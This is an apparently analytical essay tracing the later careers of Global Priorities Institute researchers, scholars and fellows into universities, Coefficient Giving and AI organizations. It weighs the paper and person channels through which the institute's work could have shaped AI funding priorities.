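# Career moves from the Global Priorities Institute to funders, AI organizations and universities

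## The institute, its posts and the two ways it could influence AI priorities

The Global Priorities Institute was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied which problems most deserve limited resources if the aim is to do the most good, counting everyone's good equally. They called this academic work global priorities research.

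AI is one of the problems that compete for those resources. Funders, companies and research groups decide every year how much money and effort to give it and which of its risks to put first. The institute could have influenced these decisions through its researchers' writing and through researchers who left Oxford for jobs at those organizations.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the Global Priorities Institute, dates it from 2017 in *Nonprofits*, a list of organizations on his website. Michelle Hutchinson advertised its first philosophy fellowships that December in *New releases* (2017), but the institute formally became part of the University of Oxford in January 2018, according to its November 2018 update. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was the founding director. Eva Vivalt announced in 2023 that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute,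 in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

The page announcing the Global Priorities Institute's closure gives the date but no reason. Research under the same name continues elsewhere. The London School of Economics (LSE) has announced a Global Priorities Research Group in philosophy, and PhilEvents lists the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* there in December 2026, with the prospect of transformative AI among its topics.

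The Global Priorities Institute's research moved towards AI over time. Its researchers worked in small groups that met to discuss a topic and then ranked the papers that might come of it. None of the seven topics listed for 2018 was AI as such. They included longtermism (the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future), coordination among donors, and whether tiny chances of enormous outcomes should settle a decision. The closest to AI was economic growth when new technologies carry a risk of catastrophe. The institute's closing page, by contrast, lists thirteen philosophy publications under risks from AI and has further headings for digital minds and the economics of AI. Fellows who left early therefore had a rather different research background from those who left late.

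The same list contains David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which disputes the idea that self-improving AI would set off runaway growth in intelligence, and Thorstad's challenge to the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Such work could make AI a lower priority, which also counts as influence on AI priorities.

### Fellows, scholars, affiliates and visitors

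Research fellows were the core of the Global Priorities Institute. Postdoctoral fellows had recently finished a PhD, and senior fellows already had a publication record. Both did research nearly full-time. On its *Vacancies* page for postdoctoral philosophers, the institute asked them to spend at least half their time on its agenda, which they helped to set, and gave them no teaching load. By January 2022 the institute had 15 full-time researchers.

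Almost every advertised post was fixed-term. The first philosophy fellowships ran for four years from September 2018. Hutchinson wrote that the Global Priorities Institute hoped to build a long-term team and to offer new contracts to people who turned out to be excellent fits. Economics posts could be shorter. The institute advertised posts starting in 2021 for two or four years, with a possible extension, and welcomed applicants who were also seeking permanent faculty jobs and might leave after a year or two to take one. Its *Current job openings* page lists the same two- or four-year choice for senior economists.

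The jobs were fixed-term, so someone who started a four-year contract in September 2018 needed a renewal or another employer by September 2022. For people who started later, the institute closed before their contracts were due to end. The Global Priorities Institute's *Post Doctoral Research Fellow* advert described a four-year philosophy post beginning in September 2022, which would have lasted until September 2026, more than a year after the institute closed. The institute's call for applications the following year gave the dates as 2023 to 2027.

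Most people had to leave the institute when their contracts ran out, whatever they thought of it or of AI. Their departures are therefore not evidence of their views, unlike resignations in many organizations, where people leave because they prefer the new job. Where they went may be evidence, but that also depended on which jobs were open that year.

The institute also employed or supported people at earlier career stages than these fellows. Predoctoral fellows in economics were junior researchers whom it employed for a limited time before they started a PhD, so they were meant to leave. The institute also supported Oxford doctoral students as Parfit Scholars in philosophy and Atkinson Scholars in economics, though the Atkinson scholarship occasionally went to a master's student. It made a small number of these awards from 2019 to 2023, including one in each subject in the academic year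 2020–21. Scholars formally belonged to an Oxford department, and the scholarship ended with the degree.

Research affiliates are harder to classify because they had a formal link to the institute but usually worked elsewhere, and their affiliation involved no change of job. Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, appears on the closing page as an affiliate, with a paper on AI that weighs economic growth against existential risk. If Jones's work has affected how anyone thinks about AI, that is influence through an affiliate, not through a career move. Counting affiliates as people who "went to" universities would overstate the academic share of the destinations by including people who already worked there.

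The institute also hosted visitors. Some were senior academics, but many more were graduate students and recent PhDs on a summer programme. By 2021 the programme lasted four weeks, and each participant wrote a piece of research in discussion with someone at the institute. That year the Global Priorities Institute had 15 full-time researchers and took in 26 early-career participants. It also had eight senior visitors, all of them remote, and 179 outside economists and philosophers attended its three online workshops. Most people who had any contact with the institute therefore had very little. Including everyone who once spent June there could make a list of "people from the institute" several times longer, but a four-week visit is weaker evidence than four years of daily work that the institute shaped what someone did later.

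### The funder and the two Forethoughts

The largest funder on the public record was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organization that makes grants across many causes. It was not the only one. The University of Oxford, in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), also credited the donors Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, and according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, Open Philanthropy gave £2 million of the start-up money while two private philanthropists committed another £2 million. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.)

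Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue AI agents, with a $36 million grant. A researcher who moved from the institute to Coefficient Giving would be joining an organization that sets AI priorities directly, by deciding who gets money.

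However, Open Philanthropy filed its later grants to the institute under its existing programme on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could harm a large part of humanity. When a funder and a research institute agree about what matters, their agreement alone doesn't show whether the research persuaded the funder or the funder picked researchers whose questions it already thought important.

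MacAskill had a leading part in two other organizations whose names are easy to confuse. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was the institute's sister charity and operated until 2024. When it launched in December 2018, it said its job was to complement the institute by supporting academics outside Oxford. It offered master's and PhD students in philosophy and economics £5,000 a year, a yearly event in Oxford and the chance to apply for full funding for their degree. Its fellows stayed at their own universities. Its *Global Priorities Fellows* page for 2022 includes doctoral students at Amsterdam and MIT.

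Forethought is a later research nonprofit, and the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry includes a warning not to confuse it with the Foundation. MacAskill describes Forethought's subject as the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems. Its researchers suggest that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of progress could happen in a few years. This work is AI macrostrategy, which is research on the large choices society faces as AI advances rather than technical work on particular systems.

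The warning matters when tracing careers because "Forethought, 2021" on a CV refers to the charity that supported academic work on global priorities in general, while "Forethought, 2025" refers to an organization that works on AI. Someone who mistakes the first for the second will find a move into AI that never took place. The charity also overlapped with the institute in staff and space. Philip Trammell, for instance, was a research fellow at the charity and an affiliate of the institute. From 2021 both organizations had offices in Trajan House, Oxford, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, so a contact made there could have come as much through the neighbouring organizations as through the institute.

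### Papers and people as channels

A channel is a route by which research reaches a decision. Two of them matter here.

In the paper channel, a text influences a reader who has never met its author. For example, an engineer at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) might read Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem". The paper explains why it is hard to design a capable artificial agent that will neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about. The engineer might then change how the company trains its agents without ever speaking to anyone from the institute.

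In the person channel, somebody brings knowledge, judgment and contacts into a job. Suppose a former fellow joins a funder, and a colleague asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe should beat a grant that will certainly help a few thousand people. The fellow spent months on that problem in a working group, and knows which replies fail and whom to call about the rest. Much of this may never have been published, because the institute's groups deliberately produced many more ideas than its researchers could write up, and dropped the less promising ones. A former fellow can still bring what they learned from those failed ideas to a new job.

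In many real cases, the institute's ideas spread through both people and papers. Hutchinson hoped that visiting researchers would take parts of the institute's work back to their home universities. A visitor might hear an argument in Oxford, then go home and publish a paper that builds on it. A policy adviser who has never heard of the institute might then read that paper. The Global Priorities Institute reported that outside authors contributed eight working papers in 2020–21, and that several of these came fairly directly out of contact with the institute, for example through visits.

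A channel can be the main one only if it changed decisions about AI and changed them more than the other channel did. Suppose a funder spends $10 million a year on a certain kind of AI research. It would have spent $4 million without the former fellow on its staff, and $8 million without the institute's papers. The fellow then accounts for $6 million and the papers for $2 million, so the person channel is the main one. If the funder would have spent $10 million anyway, neither channel had any influence, however senior the fellow or well known the papers.

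The separate effects of the two channels do not always add up to their combined effect. If the fellow won colleagues over by circulating one of the papers, removing either the fellow or the paper might undo the whole effect, so both channels would get credit for the same money. But if either one would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, and neither appears to have had any effect. In such cases, there may be no good answer to which channel mattered more, even for someone who knows all the facts.

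Fellows' later moves into AI may also reflect a selection effect, meaning that they result from who joined the institute rather than from its influence. Hutchinson's advert asked for genuine interest in effective altruism and in global priorities research, and the Global Priorities Institute later acknowledged that the effective altruism community played an important role in its hiring. Concern about AI was already common in that community. A fellow who went on to work on AI might have been moving in that direction before coming to Oxford, in which case the institute may have helped but was not the reason.

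The natural comparison group for the fellows would be applicants whom the institute narrowly turned down. If those applicants took AI jobs about as often as the fellows did, the time in Oxford probably had little effect on where the fellows went to work. It could still have changed what they did in those jobs, which is harder to observe and arguably matters more. Judging the influence of papers also involves a selection problem, since people who look up an article on existential risk tend to care about the subject already.

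## What staff lists and fellowship records show about destinations

The simplest way to find out where the Global Priorities Institute's researchers went is to look up everyone on its staff page at two dates. The *Our team* page listed 16 employed researchers in June 2022 and 16 in early 2025, a few months before the institute closed. Seven people are on both lists, which makes 25 people in all.

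The 25 employed researchers are the people the page lists as director, assistant director, or senior, postdoctoral or predoctoral fellow. The count excludes operations staff, the board of advisors, research affiliates, and the Parfit and Atkinson Scholars, who are also listed on the page.

The June 2022 list survives in an unrelated website's copy of a page that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, stored on 23 June that year. Its list of seven postdoctoral fellows matches the Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, which names the same seven as having joined between autumn 2020 and January 2022.

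The two lists, from June 2022 and early 2025, over-represent people who stayed a long time. Someone who started a four-year fellowship between mid-2018 and the end of 2024, and didn't leave early, would be on at least one list. A predoctoral fellow on a one-year contract would be on a list only if the contract covered one of those dates. Anyone who left before June 2022 is on neither list.

The Global Priorities Institute's closing page fills part of the gap, because it puts a star next to every author who was on the staff. Six starred authors are on neither list as employed researchers. They are Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness; Eva Vivalt, who became director after the first list and had left by the second; the economists Julian Jamison and Mattie Toma; and two other economists. Vivalt's plan for the institute describes Jamison as on leave from the University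 of Exeter and Toma as visiting from Warwick Business School. Adding these six to the 25 gives 31 people.

Even 31 is too low, because the University of Oxford has a page for a predoctoral fellow who is on neither list and has no star. There must have been several others like that.

### The nine who left between the lists

Nine people on the June 2022 list were no longer employed researchers by early 2025. Two of them, the economists Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Benjamin Tereick, went to Coefficient Giving. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had been assistant director for economics, and Tereick had been a postdoctoral fellow.

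Four philosophers held university posts. Hilary Greaves, who had stepped down as director in 2022, was a professor at Oxford and also held a position at the Institute for Future Studies. Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad were assistant professors at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad was a fellow at the institute from 2020 to 2023, according to a profile on the site of MINT Lab, a research group where Thorstad is an affiliate. Christian Tarsney, formerly assistant director for philosophy, was at the University of Texas at Austin. Tarsney's own profile lists the post as senior research fellow with the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative.

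The remaining three were predoctoral fellows in economics. The institute published its predoctoral placements without names, so its list doesn't show which university, if any, each of them joined.

None of the six more senior leavers had gone to an AI company or an AI institute. Anyone counting in early 2025 would have concluded that the institute's researchers left for universities and one funder. Both economists went to the funder and all four philosophers to universities, which is striking, but six people are too few to establish a pattern.

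Former staff who went to universities are also much easier to trace through the institute's website than those who went to the funder. The early-2025 staff page lists all four philosophers as senior research affiliates, with their universities next to their names, but it does not list O'Keeffe-O'Donovan or Tereick, the two who went to the funder.

### The sixteen who were there near the end

Of the 16 people on the early-2025 list, four were predoctoral fellows, three in economics and one in psychology. The other 12 had to find something else by the end of July, if they had not already.

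William MacAskill later co-founded Forethought, a nonprofit focused on AI macrostrategy. Adam Bales joined the institute as a postdoctoral fellow in October 2021 and became assistant director for philosophy. He now works at Google DeepMind, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, and *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Hayden Wilkinson is a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. Teruji Thomas was still at Oxford in December 2025, as a senior research fellow in philosophy.

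Andreas Mogensen's destination counts as unknown here. In May 2026, ten months after the institute closed, the University of Oxford's page on Mogensen still listed the post at the institute, probably because nobody had updated the page. Some of the entries that look settled could also rely on outdated pages. Tarsney's profile, for example, still mentions an affiliation with the institute, so the Texas post may be out of date too.

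Seven others have no later post in these records. Timothy Williamson, Tomi Francis and Elliott Thornley were postdoctoral fellows in philosophy, and Loren Fryxell and Alexis Ghersengorin were postdoctoral fellows in economics. Brad Saad was a senior fellow in philosophy and Lucius Caviola a senior fellow in psychology.

The later posts of people who wrote about AI or digital minds seem more likely to be unknown. The institute's closing page lists work under its headings for those subjects by five of the eight people whose later posts are unknown, but by only four of the ten people on the staff lists whose later posts are known. Of the five, Thornley wrote about agents that will accept being shut down, Ghersengorin about delegating decisions to AI, and Saad, Caviola and Mogensen about digital minds. If writing about AI makes a job in AI more likely, the known posts understate the number of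 people who went to AI organizations.

### The destination table

The table below groups people by the last post they held on either list, so Bales is in the first row. The six starred authors are in the fourth row. According to a comment by the philosopher David Chalmers under the Daily Nous post, Butlin is at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing and moral status of AI systems. Vivalt is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, according to *Extended Bio*. Jamison is a professor at Exeter, and Toma is an assistant professor at Warwick.

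| Post at the institute | Funder | AI institute | AI company | University | Other | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors, assistant directors and senior fellows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Predoctoral fellows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Staff on neither list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 31 |

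"Unknown" means that the staff lists, profiles and fellowship records show no later post for a named person. The person may still have a job, and a further search might find it.

Universities are the most common known destination, accounting for nine of the 14 people whose destinations are known, or 64 percent. But the destinations of more than half of the 31 people on the lists are unknown. Of the 18 who were not predoctoral fellows, ten have a known later post: six at universities, two at a funder, one at an AI institute and one at an AI company. If the other eight are all at universities, the university share is 14 of 18, or 78 percent. If they all went to AI organizations, the AI share is ten of 18, or 56 percent, and the university share falls to a third. Neither extreme is likely, but the records do not rule out an AI majority among the more senior staff.

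The university column also includes four people who never changed jobs in the usual sense. Vivalt and Jamison were on leave from their universities, Toma was visiting from one, and Greaves was an Oxford philosopher before, during and after the directorship. Without them, universities account for five of the ten known destinations, and funders and AI organizations account for the other five. Thomas stayed at Oxford, so only Tarsney, Barrett, Thorstad and Wilkinson moved to a different university, one fewer than the number who went to funders or AI organizations.

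I would not rely much on a margin of one person. The margin also depends partly on MacAskill, who was on the institute's staff and helped found Forethought rather than being recruited by it.

 

An employer's name is also a poor guide to what someone works on. Tarsney has recently begun to think about philosophical questions concerning AI, and Thorstad wrote some of the institute's most sceptical papers on the subject. The table lists both under "university", although one of them might affect how people rank AI risks more than a colleague at an AI company who does not work on that question. The table also counts the founder of an organization the same as a postdoctoral fellow, so column totals do not measure influence.

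People also move from AI organizations to the institute. According to the University of Oxford, Thornley finished an Oxford doctorate in 2022 and was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in 2023, before becoming a postdoctoral fellow at the institute later that year. If Thornley's next job were at an AI organization, the table would show a move from the institute into AI but omit the earlier fellowship.

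### Adding affiliates and scholars

The early-2025 page lists 15 research affiliates and gives a university for each. Six are already in the table: the four philosophers who had left the staff, plus Jamison and Toma. The other nine include Chad Jones at Stanford and Maya Eden, then at Brandeis University. The June 2022 page lists one more affiliate who is not in the table, but it doesn't give affiliates' employers.

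Suppose these ten people count as "people from the institute". The number of known destinations rises from 14 to 23, and the number at universities from nine to 18. The university share goes up from 64 to 78 percent, though most of the new entries are academics whom the institute never employed. Together with the stricter count above, that gives three answers from almost the same records:

| Whom the count includes | Known destinations | At universities | University share |
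|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, without the four who already had their university posts | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All staff | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| All staff and affiliates | 23 | 18 | 78% |

The first row is the most useful for showing where people went, because it comes closest to a count of actual moves. The third row is better for showing how many academics had a formal link to the institute.

The two pages name eight Parfit and Atkinson Scholars. One, Thornley, joined the staff, and another, Philip Trammell, was also an affiliate and was at Stanford by early 2025. The other six have no later post in these records. Including these six would raise the total to 47 people, 24 of them with unknown destinations, and would add no known destinations. They could still matter to the final picture, because a doctoral student who spent years on the institute's questions may have had more contact with it than many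 affiliates did.

Thornley's and Wilkinson's cases show why to count people rather than posts. Wilkinson's CV lists a visiting fellowship at the institute from November 2019 to March 2020 and a postdoctoral fellowship from 2021. Adding separate totals for scholars, visitors and staff would count Thornley and Wilkinson twice each.

### Where the predoctoral fellows went

The individual destinations of the seven predoctoral fellows in the table are unknown, but the institute's closing page lists a total of 14 PhD placements from its economics programme. Nine are in the United States: two at Chicago and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT and MIT's Sloan business school. The other five are in Europe: two at LSE and one each at Oxford, the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich.

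Six of the seven predoctoral fellows on the staff lists were economists. If each of the 14 placements is a different person, at least eight of those people were on neither list. This suggests that two snapshots can miss many people on short contracts.

The institute did not publish how many economics fellows went on to something other than a PhD, so the share who did a PhD can only be roughly estimated. Both lists have three economics fellows, and the posts lasted one or two years. If the average stay was 18 months, about two fellows left each year, or about 12 over the six years from 2019 to 2025. The 14 placements slightly exceed that estimate, so most fellows probably went on to a PhD.

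When the Global Priorities Institute announced its predoctoral programme, it asked for applicants who intended to pursue an academic career in global priorities research, and promised the training they would need to get into a leading graduate programme. It discouraged people who wanted to work in mainstream development economics or domestic policy analysis. The institute's *Predoctoral Research Fellow Economics 2020* advert divided the job roughly equally between assisting a faculty member, doing independent research on the institute's agenda, and helping to plan the institute's research.

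The placements therefore show that the programme succeeded in preparing people for doctorates in economics, which was its purpose. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because the institute chose people who already wanted academic careers, and a place on a PhD programme does not show what the student will study. A doctorate is also only a first destination. In the United States, one in economics usually takes five or six years, so someone who started in 2021 would be looking for a job in 2026 or 2027. Moving all six economists on the staff lists from "unknown" to "university" would raise the university total from nine to 15 of 31, but it would count students who have not yet chosen a career together with established professors.

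### The 2022 fellowship cohort

The Forethought Foundation's fellows should be counted separately because they stayed at their own universities. The foundation posted its first call for applications on PhilJobs, with a deadline in December 2018 and payments due to begin in September 2019.

The Forethought Foundation named 37 fellows in its 2022 cohort. Eighteen were in economics or closely related programmes and 15 in philosophy, including the history and philosophy of science. The other four were in politics, psychology, law, and a joint law and doctoral programme. All but three were current or incoming doctoral students. They came from 22 universities, and only four were at Oxford.

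One of the 37 had already been a predoctoral fellow at the institute and was in the second year of a PhD at Georgetown. This matches the Georgetown placement on the institute's closing page, so adding the two totals would count this fellow twice.

The later careers of the cohort are almost entirely missing from these records. According to Daily Nous, one fellow has since held a fellowship on AI issues sponsored by the Future of Life Foundation, while still a graduate student in philosophy. The records list no later post for the other 36. One known link to an AI organization is too little to support any estimate of how many of the cohort went into AI.

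The fellows' descriptions of their research are more informative because they show what the group was interested in at the start. Six of the 37 mentioned AI or automation, on topics including artificial moral agency, the effect of machine learning on innovation, and how the tax system should respond to automation. Since these six were already interested when the fellowship began, only a later count of more than six fellows working on AI, or evidence about particular people, would suggest that the fellowship had drawn anyone towards the subject.

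Some fellows are easier to trace through their writing than through their jobs. At least four of the 37 have a paper listed on the institute's closing page. The four papers cover time discounting, bias about time, aggregating many people's interests, and estimating the long-term effects of a policy, and none is about AI. One dates from 2021, before the 2022 cohort began, so its author was already in contact with the institute's research.

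### Summer visitors

PhilEvents' *CFA*, a call for applications, invited PhD students and early-career researchers to visit the Global Priorities Institute during Oxford's eight-week summer term in 2019. By 2021 the institute had a shorter summer programme, the Early Career Conference Programme. In 2023 it merged that programme with the Forethought Foundation's fellowship to form the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, which ran from 12 June to 7 July that year, according to PhilEvents' *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*.

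The merger changed what "Global Priorities Fellow" means on a CV. Fellows in the 2022 cohort received money from the charity and may never have worked at the Global Priorities Institute, while those in 2023 spent four weeks there developing a research proposal under a supervisor. The institute treated the two groups as different, allowing former fellows of the charity to apply for the new programme if they had not been on the old summer one. It held no programme in 2024 and planned the next for 15 June to 10 July 2025, weeks before it closed.

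These records have no full list of participants, so they don't show where the 26 people from 2021 went. The institute reported that five of that year's eight senior visitors were collaborating with its researchers or pursuing projects very close to its own. The visitors took part remotely, so they did not have to travel or change jobs.

The few visitors the institute named are a poor sample, because it picked them from a much larger number to encourage applications. Its vacancies page quotes three past visitors who enjoyed their stay. One of them, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, now works at Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that a third of all visitors joined AI companies.

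Another approach is to look for people from the institute among the staff of AI organizations. The Daily Nous post and its later update name 13 philosophers who work or have held fellowships at AI companies, or on AI at other organizations outside universities. Bales is the only one on either of the institute's staff lists. Carlsmith, a former visitor to the institute, and the fellow from the 2022 cohort are also among the 13. The list leaves out economists. It is also incomplete, and readers added many more names in the comments, including Butlin's.

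One in 13 is a small share of the philosophers in AI, but the institute was a small employer. Its two staff lists also include 13 philosophers, one of whom is on the Daily Nous list. That rate is probably much higher than in academic philosophy as a whole, where thousands of people have never worked for an AI organization, but it could be due to a selection effect just as easily as to the institute's influence.

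## Researchers who moved to philanthropic funders

The economists Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Benjamin Tereick are the only former Global Priorities Institute staff known to have joined a funder, and both went to Coefficient Giving. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, has the most say over its AI funding. She was an Atkinson Scholar but never on the institute's staff, so a count of former employees omits her.

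All three joined between 2021 and 2023, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. By early 2026, Oehlsen and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan worked on AI, and the third made grants for forecasting, which partly concerned AI. Oehlsen and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan did not go straight from the institute into AI funding. Both started in global health and moved to AI years later, as the funder expanded its AI work.

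### Emily Oehlsen

Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, recounts Oehlsen's early career there in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* (2024). She started in April 2021 as a research fellow on the global health and wellbeing cause prioritization team, which studies what problems in that area the funder should take on. She began co-running the team in March 2022. By early 2023 she was in effect running the whole global health programme, and she became its managing director that July.

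Emily Oehlsen had no responsibility for AI until March 2025, almost four years after she joined. That month, Berger (2025) announced in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Oehlsen had become president. She had led biosecurity since mid-2024 and was now adding AI. She still led both in August 2026, according to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Emily Oehlsen*.

Her time as a scholar may have overlapped with her work at the funder. The Global Priorities Institute still listed her as an Atkinson Scholar in June 2022, 14 months after she started at the funder and three months after she began to co-run a team. She may have been finishing her Oxford doctorate while she worked, or the institute may not have updated the page, which also describes one of its advisers as an analyst at the "Open Philanthropy Project", an older form of the funder's name. The dates therefore don't establish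 that she learned about priorities at the institute before taking that knowledge to the funder.

Oehlsen had also worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, before she joined the funder. Berger describes her work there and at Uber as policy and research. The DeepMind job gave her experience at an AI company before she oversaw any AI grants, and it seems at least as likely to have shaped her views on AI as a scholarship in economics. Her staff profile mentions DeepMind and the Oxford doctorate but not the institute, while the profiles of O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Tereick do mention the institute.

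Emily Oehlsen's work has one clear overlap with that of the institute, whose economists also worked on philanthropic decisions. While she led global health, she published an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* on how philanthropists should choose causes. Her author page on VoxDev, a development economics site, lists a July 2024 piece on how a grantmaker should pick problems if it wants the most impact per dollar. But the funder had been choosing causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability since well before she arrived, so she could have learned this way of thinking on the job.

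Oehlsen oversaw more than $900 million in grants while she ran global health, and by August 2026 the teams she had managed had allocated over $2 billion. The yearly totals for AI safety and biosecurity below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the figures for the technical AI safety team alone come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which Berger wrote.

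| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (technical work, security and building the field) | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Technical AI safety team alone | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

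These totals show how big Oehlsen's job is, but much of the increase would probably have happened without her, because another president would have seen the same reasons for it. The funder says that many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, sooner than they used to. It also says that AI agents have become good at writing software and that the revenue of AI companies has grown at an unprecedented rate. Finally, it expects new donors to enter the field and wants organizations there to be ready for their money.

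The funder argues that money organizations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. Researchers at the institute also studied when to give. "Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World", by Philip Trammell, a scholar and later an affiliate, makes a case for investing money and giving it away later. If the paper had any effect on the funder's AI grants, the recent rush to spend suggests that other considerations outweighed it.

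Oehlsen's influence is easier to imagine given how the funder makes decisions. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, the funder approved an initial $10 million for it. Decisions this quick leave little time to read new papers, so they depend heavily on what the grantmaker already knows and believes. This makes the choice of people more important.

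Berger also moved from global health to AI, without being on the institute's staff, so the institute should not be credited with turning a global health specialist towards AI. He worked on global health for most of his time at the funder, and he writes in his letter that he at first doubted AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow down, but it didn't. Otis Reid joined in the same year as Oehlsen, also in a junior role, and now leads global health. The funder evidently promotes people quickly and moves them where it needs them, whether or not they have worked at the institute.

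### Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan was the institute's assistant director for economics from 2018 to 2022. He then served as acting director until 2023, after Hilary Greaves and before Eva Vivalt held the post of director.

He joined the funder in 2022 as lead researcher on cause prioritization, with a focus on global health, according to Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*. The acting directorship and the new job seem to overlap. The public dates are only years, so he may have done both for a few months, or one date may be slightly off.

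He joined the team that Oehlsen had begun to co-run that March. Two people with ties to the institute then worked in the same small part of the funder, neither of them on AI. This could be because contacts made in Oxford helped with hiring, or because a team comparing social problems wanted economists who had thought about how to compare them, and the dates fit both explanations.

In at least his first job at the funder, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan returned to global health, a subject closer to his earlier training than to much of the institute's agenda. He had taken a master's degree in economics for development at Oxford in 2012, before the institute existed, and then a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania.

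By January 2026 he was Program Director, Technical AI Safety, a change his profile describes as recent. He had probably worked on global health for about three years before that. A count of career moves would therefore have listed him as moving into global health in 2023 and into AI in 2026.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's title is a poor guide to how much money he controls. Peter Favaloro has the same title and leads the whole technical AI safety programme, according to Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro*. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totalling $157 million, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan may have arrived too late to handle many of them. In a hiring post from spring 2026, Coefficient Giving estimated that each grantmaker on its catastrophic risk teams is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average. Many handle over $50 million in their first year. A program director probably handles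 more than the average, but there is no public figure for O'Keeffe-O'Donovan.

Berger admitted in 2025 that the funder had expanded its technical AI safety grants too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire qualified senior people. This gave it a reason to move an experienced researcher into the work. It had looked for an outside specialist with extensive experience to run the programme, but failed to find one and gave the job to Favaloro at the end of 2024.

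Favaloro had been a graduate student at the London School of Economics, researched the economics of public goods, and worked at Bridgewater, an investment firm. At the funder he oversaw cause prioritization among catastrophic risks before he took over technical AI safety. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also had a background in economics and made the same move, but Favaloro's profile shows no time at the institute. So if O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had stayed in Oxford, the funder would probably have filled the post with someone from a similar background.

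He may still do the job differently from whoever the funder would otherwise have hired. Someone who spent years discussing how to weigh a safe benefit against a small chance of a larger one might be more willing to back an unusual alignment project, or more suspicious of a weak argument for one. But this difference would show up in particular grants, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary good judgment.

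### Benjamin Tereick

Of the three, only Tereick continued his institute research in his new job. His doctorate, from Rotterdam, was on judgment aggregation, or combining many people's estimates into a single better one. At the institute he studied how to combine forecasts of the distant future and of catastrophic risks, and how to give forecasters the right incentives, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Benjamin Tereick*.

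It is hard to reward forecasters for good answers to such questions. The usual method is to wait, compare their predictions with what happened, and pay the accurate ones more. But few people will work harder today for a payment in 2100, and a forecaster who correctly predicts that a catastrophe will kill everyone won't be alive to be paid. Getting honest and careful estimates of these risks requires another way to reward people, or a better way to combine the estimates they already give.

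Tereick (2024) writes in *New Grantmaking Program* that he joined the funder in August 2023 to lead its forecasting grants and its internal forecasting. His team had two full-time members at the start of 2024, and in February the funder announced forecasting as an official grant area.

The funder's grantmakers had been predicting the outcomes of their own grants since its early days. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026) records a $5.5 million grant in May 2022 to Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's forecasts. The AI governance team handled forecasting grants before Tereick took charge of them, and his one full-time colleague moved over from that team.

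By one public tally, the forecasting fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, less than a twentieth of what the funder committed to AI safety. It paid for forecasting tournaments, research on methods, and tools that use AI to make predictions cheaper or more accurate. It was especially interested in risks from AI and biotechnology, where a bad judgment could be disastrous.

The internal forecasting may have mattered more than these grants. A grantmaker who funds a new test of AI systems might put a 60 percent chance on an AI company using it within a year, then check a year later. If the system for making and scoring such predictions is good, grantmakers can learn where they tend to be overconfident. An economist who manages a small budget could therefore improve how the funder spends a very large one. It is unclear how much this happened, though the funder had already published a report on the accuracy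 of its forecasts in 2022, before Tereick arrived.

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's newsletter still invited proposals for projects that use AI to improve forecasts. Coefficient Giving now lists its separate forecasting fund as inactive as of 30 March 2026. The most important forecasting grants continue through other funds, including the main AI fund, where they presumably have to compete with other ways of reducing the same risks.

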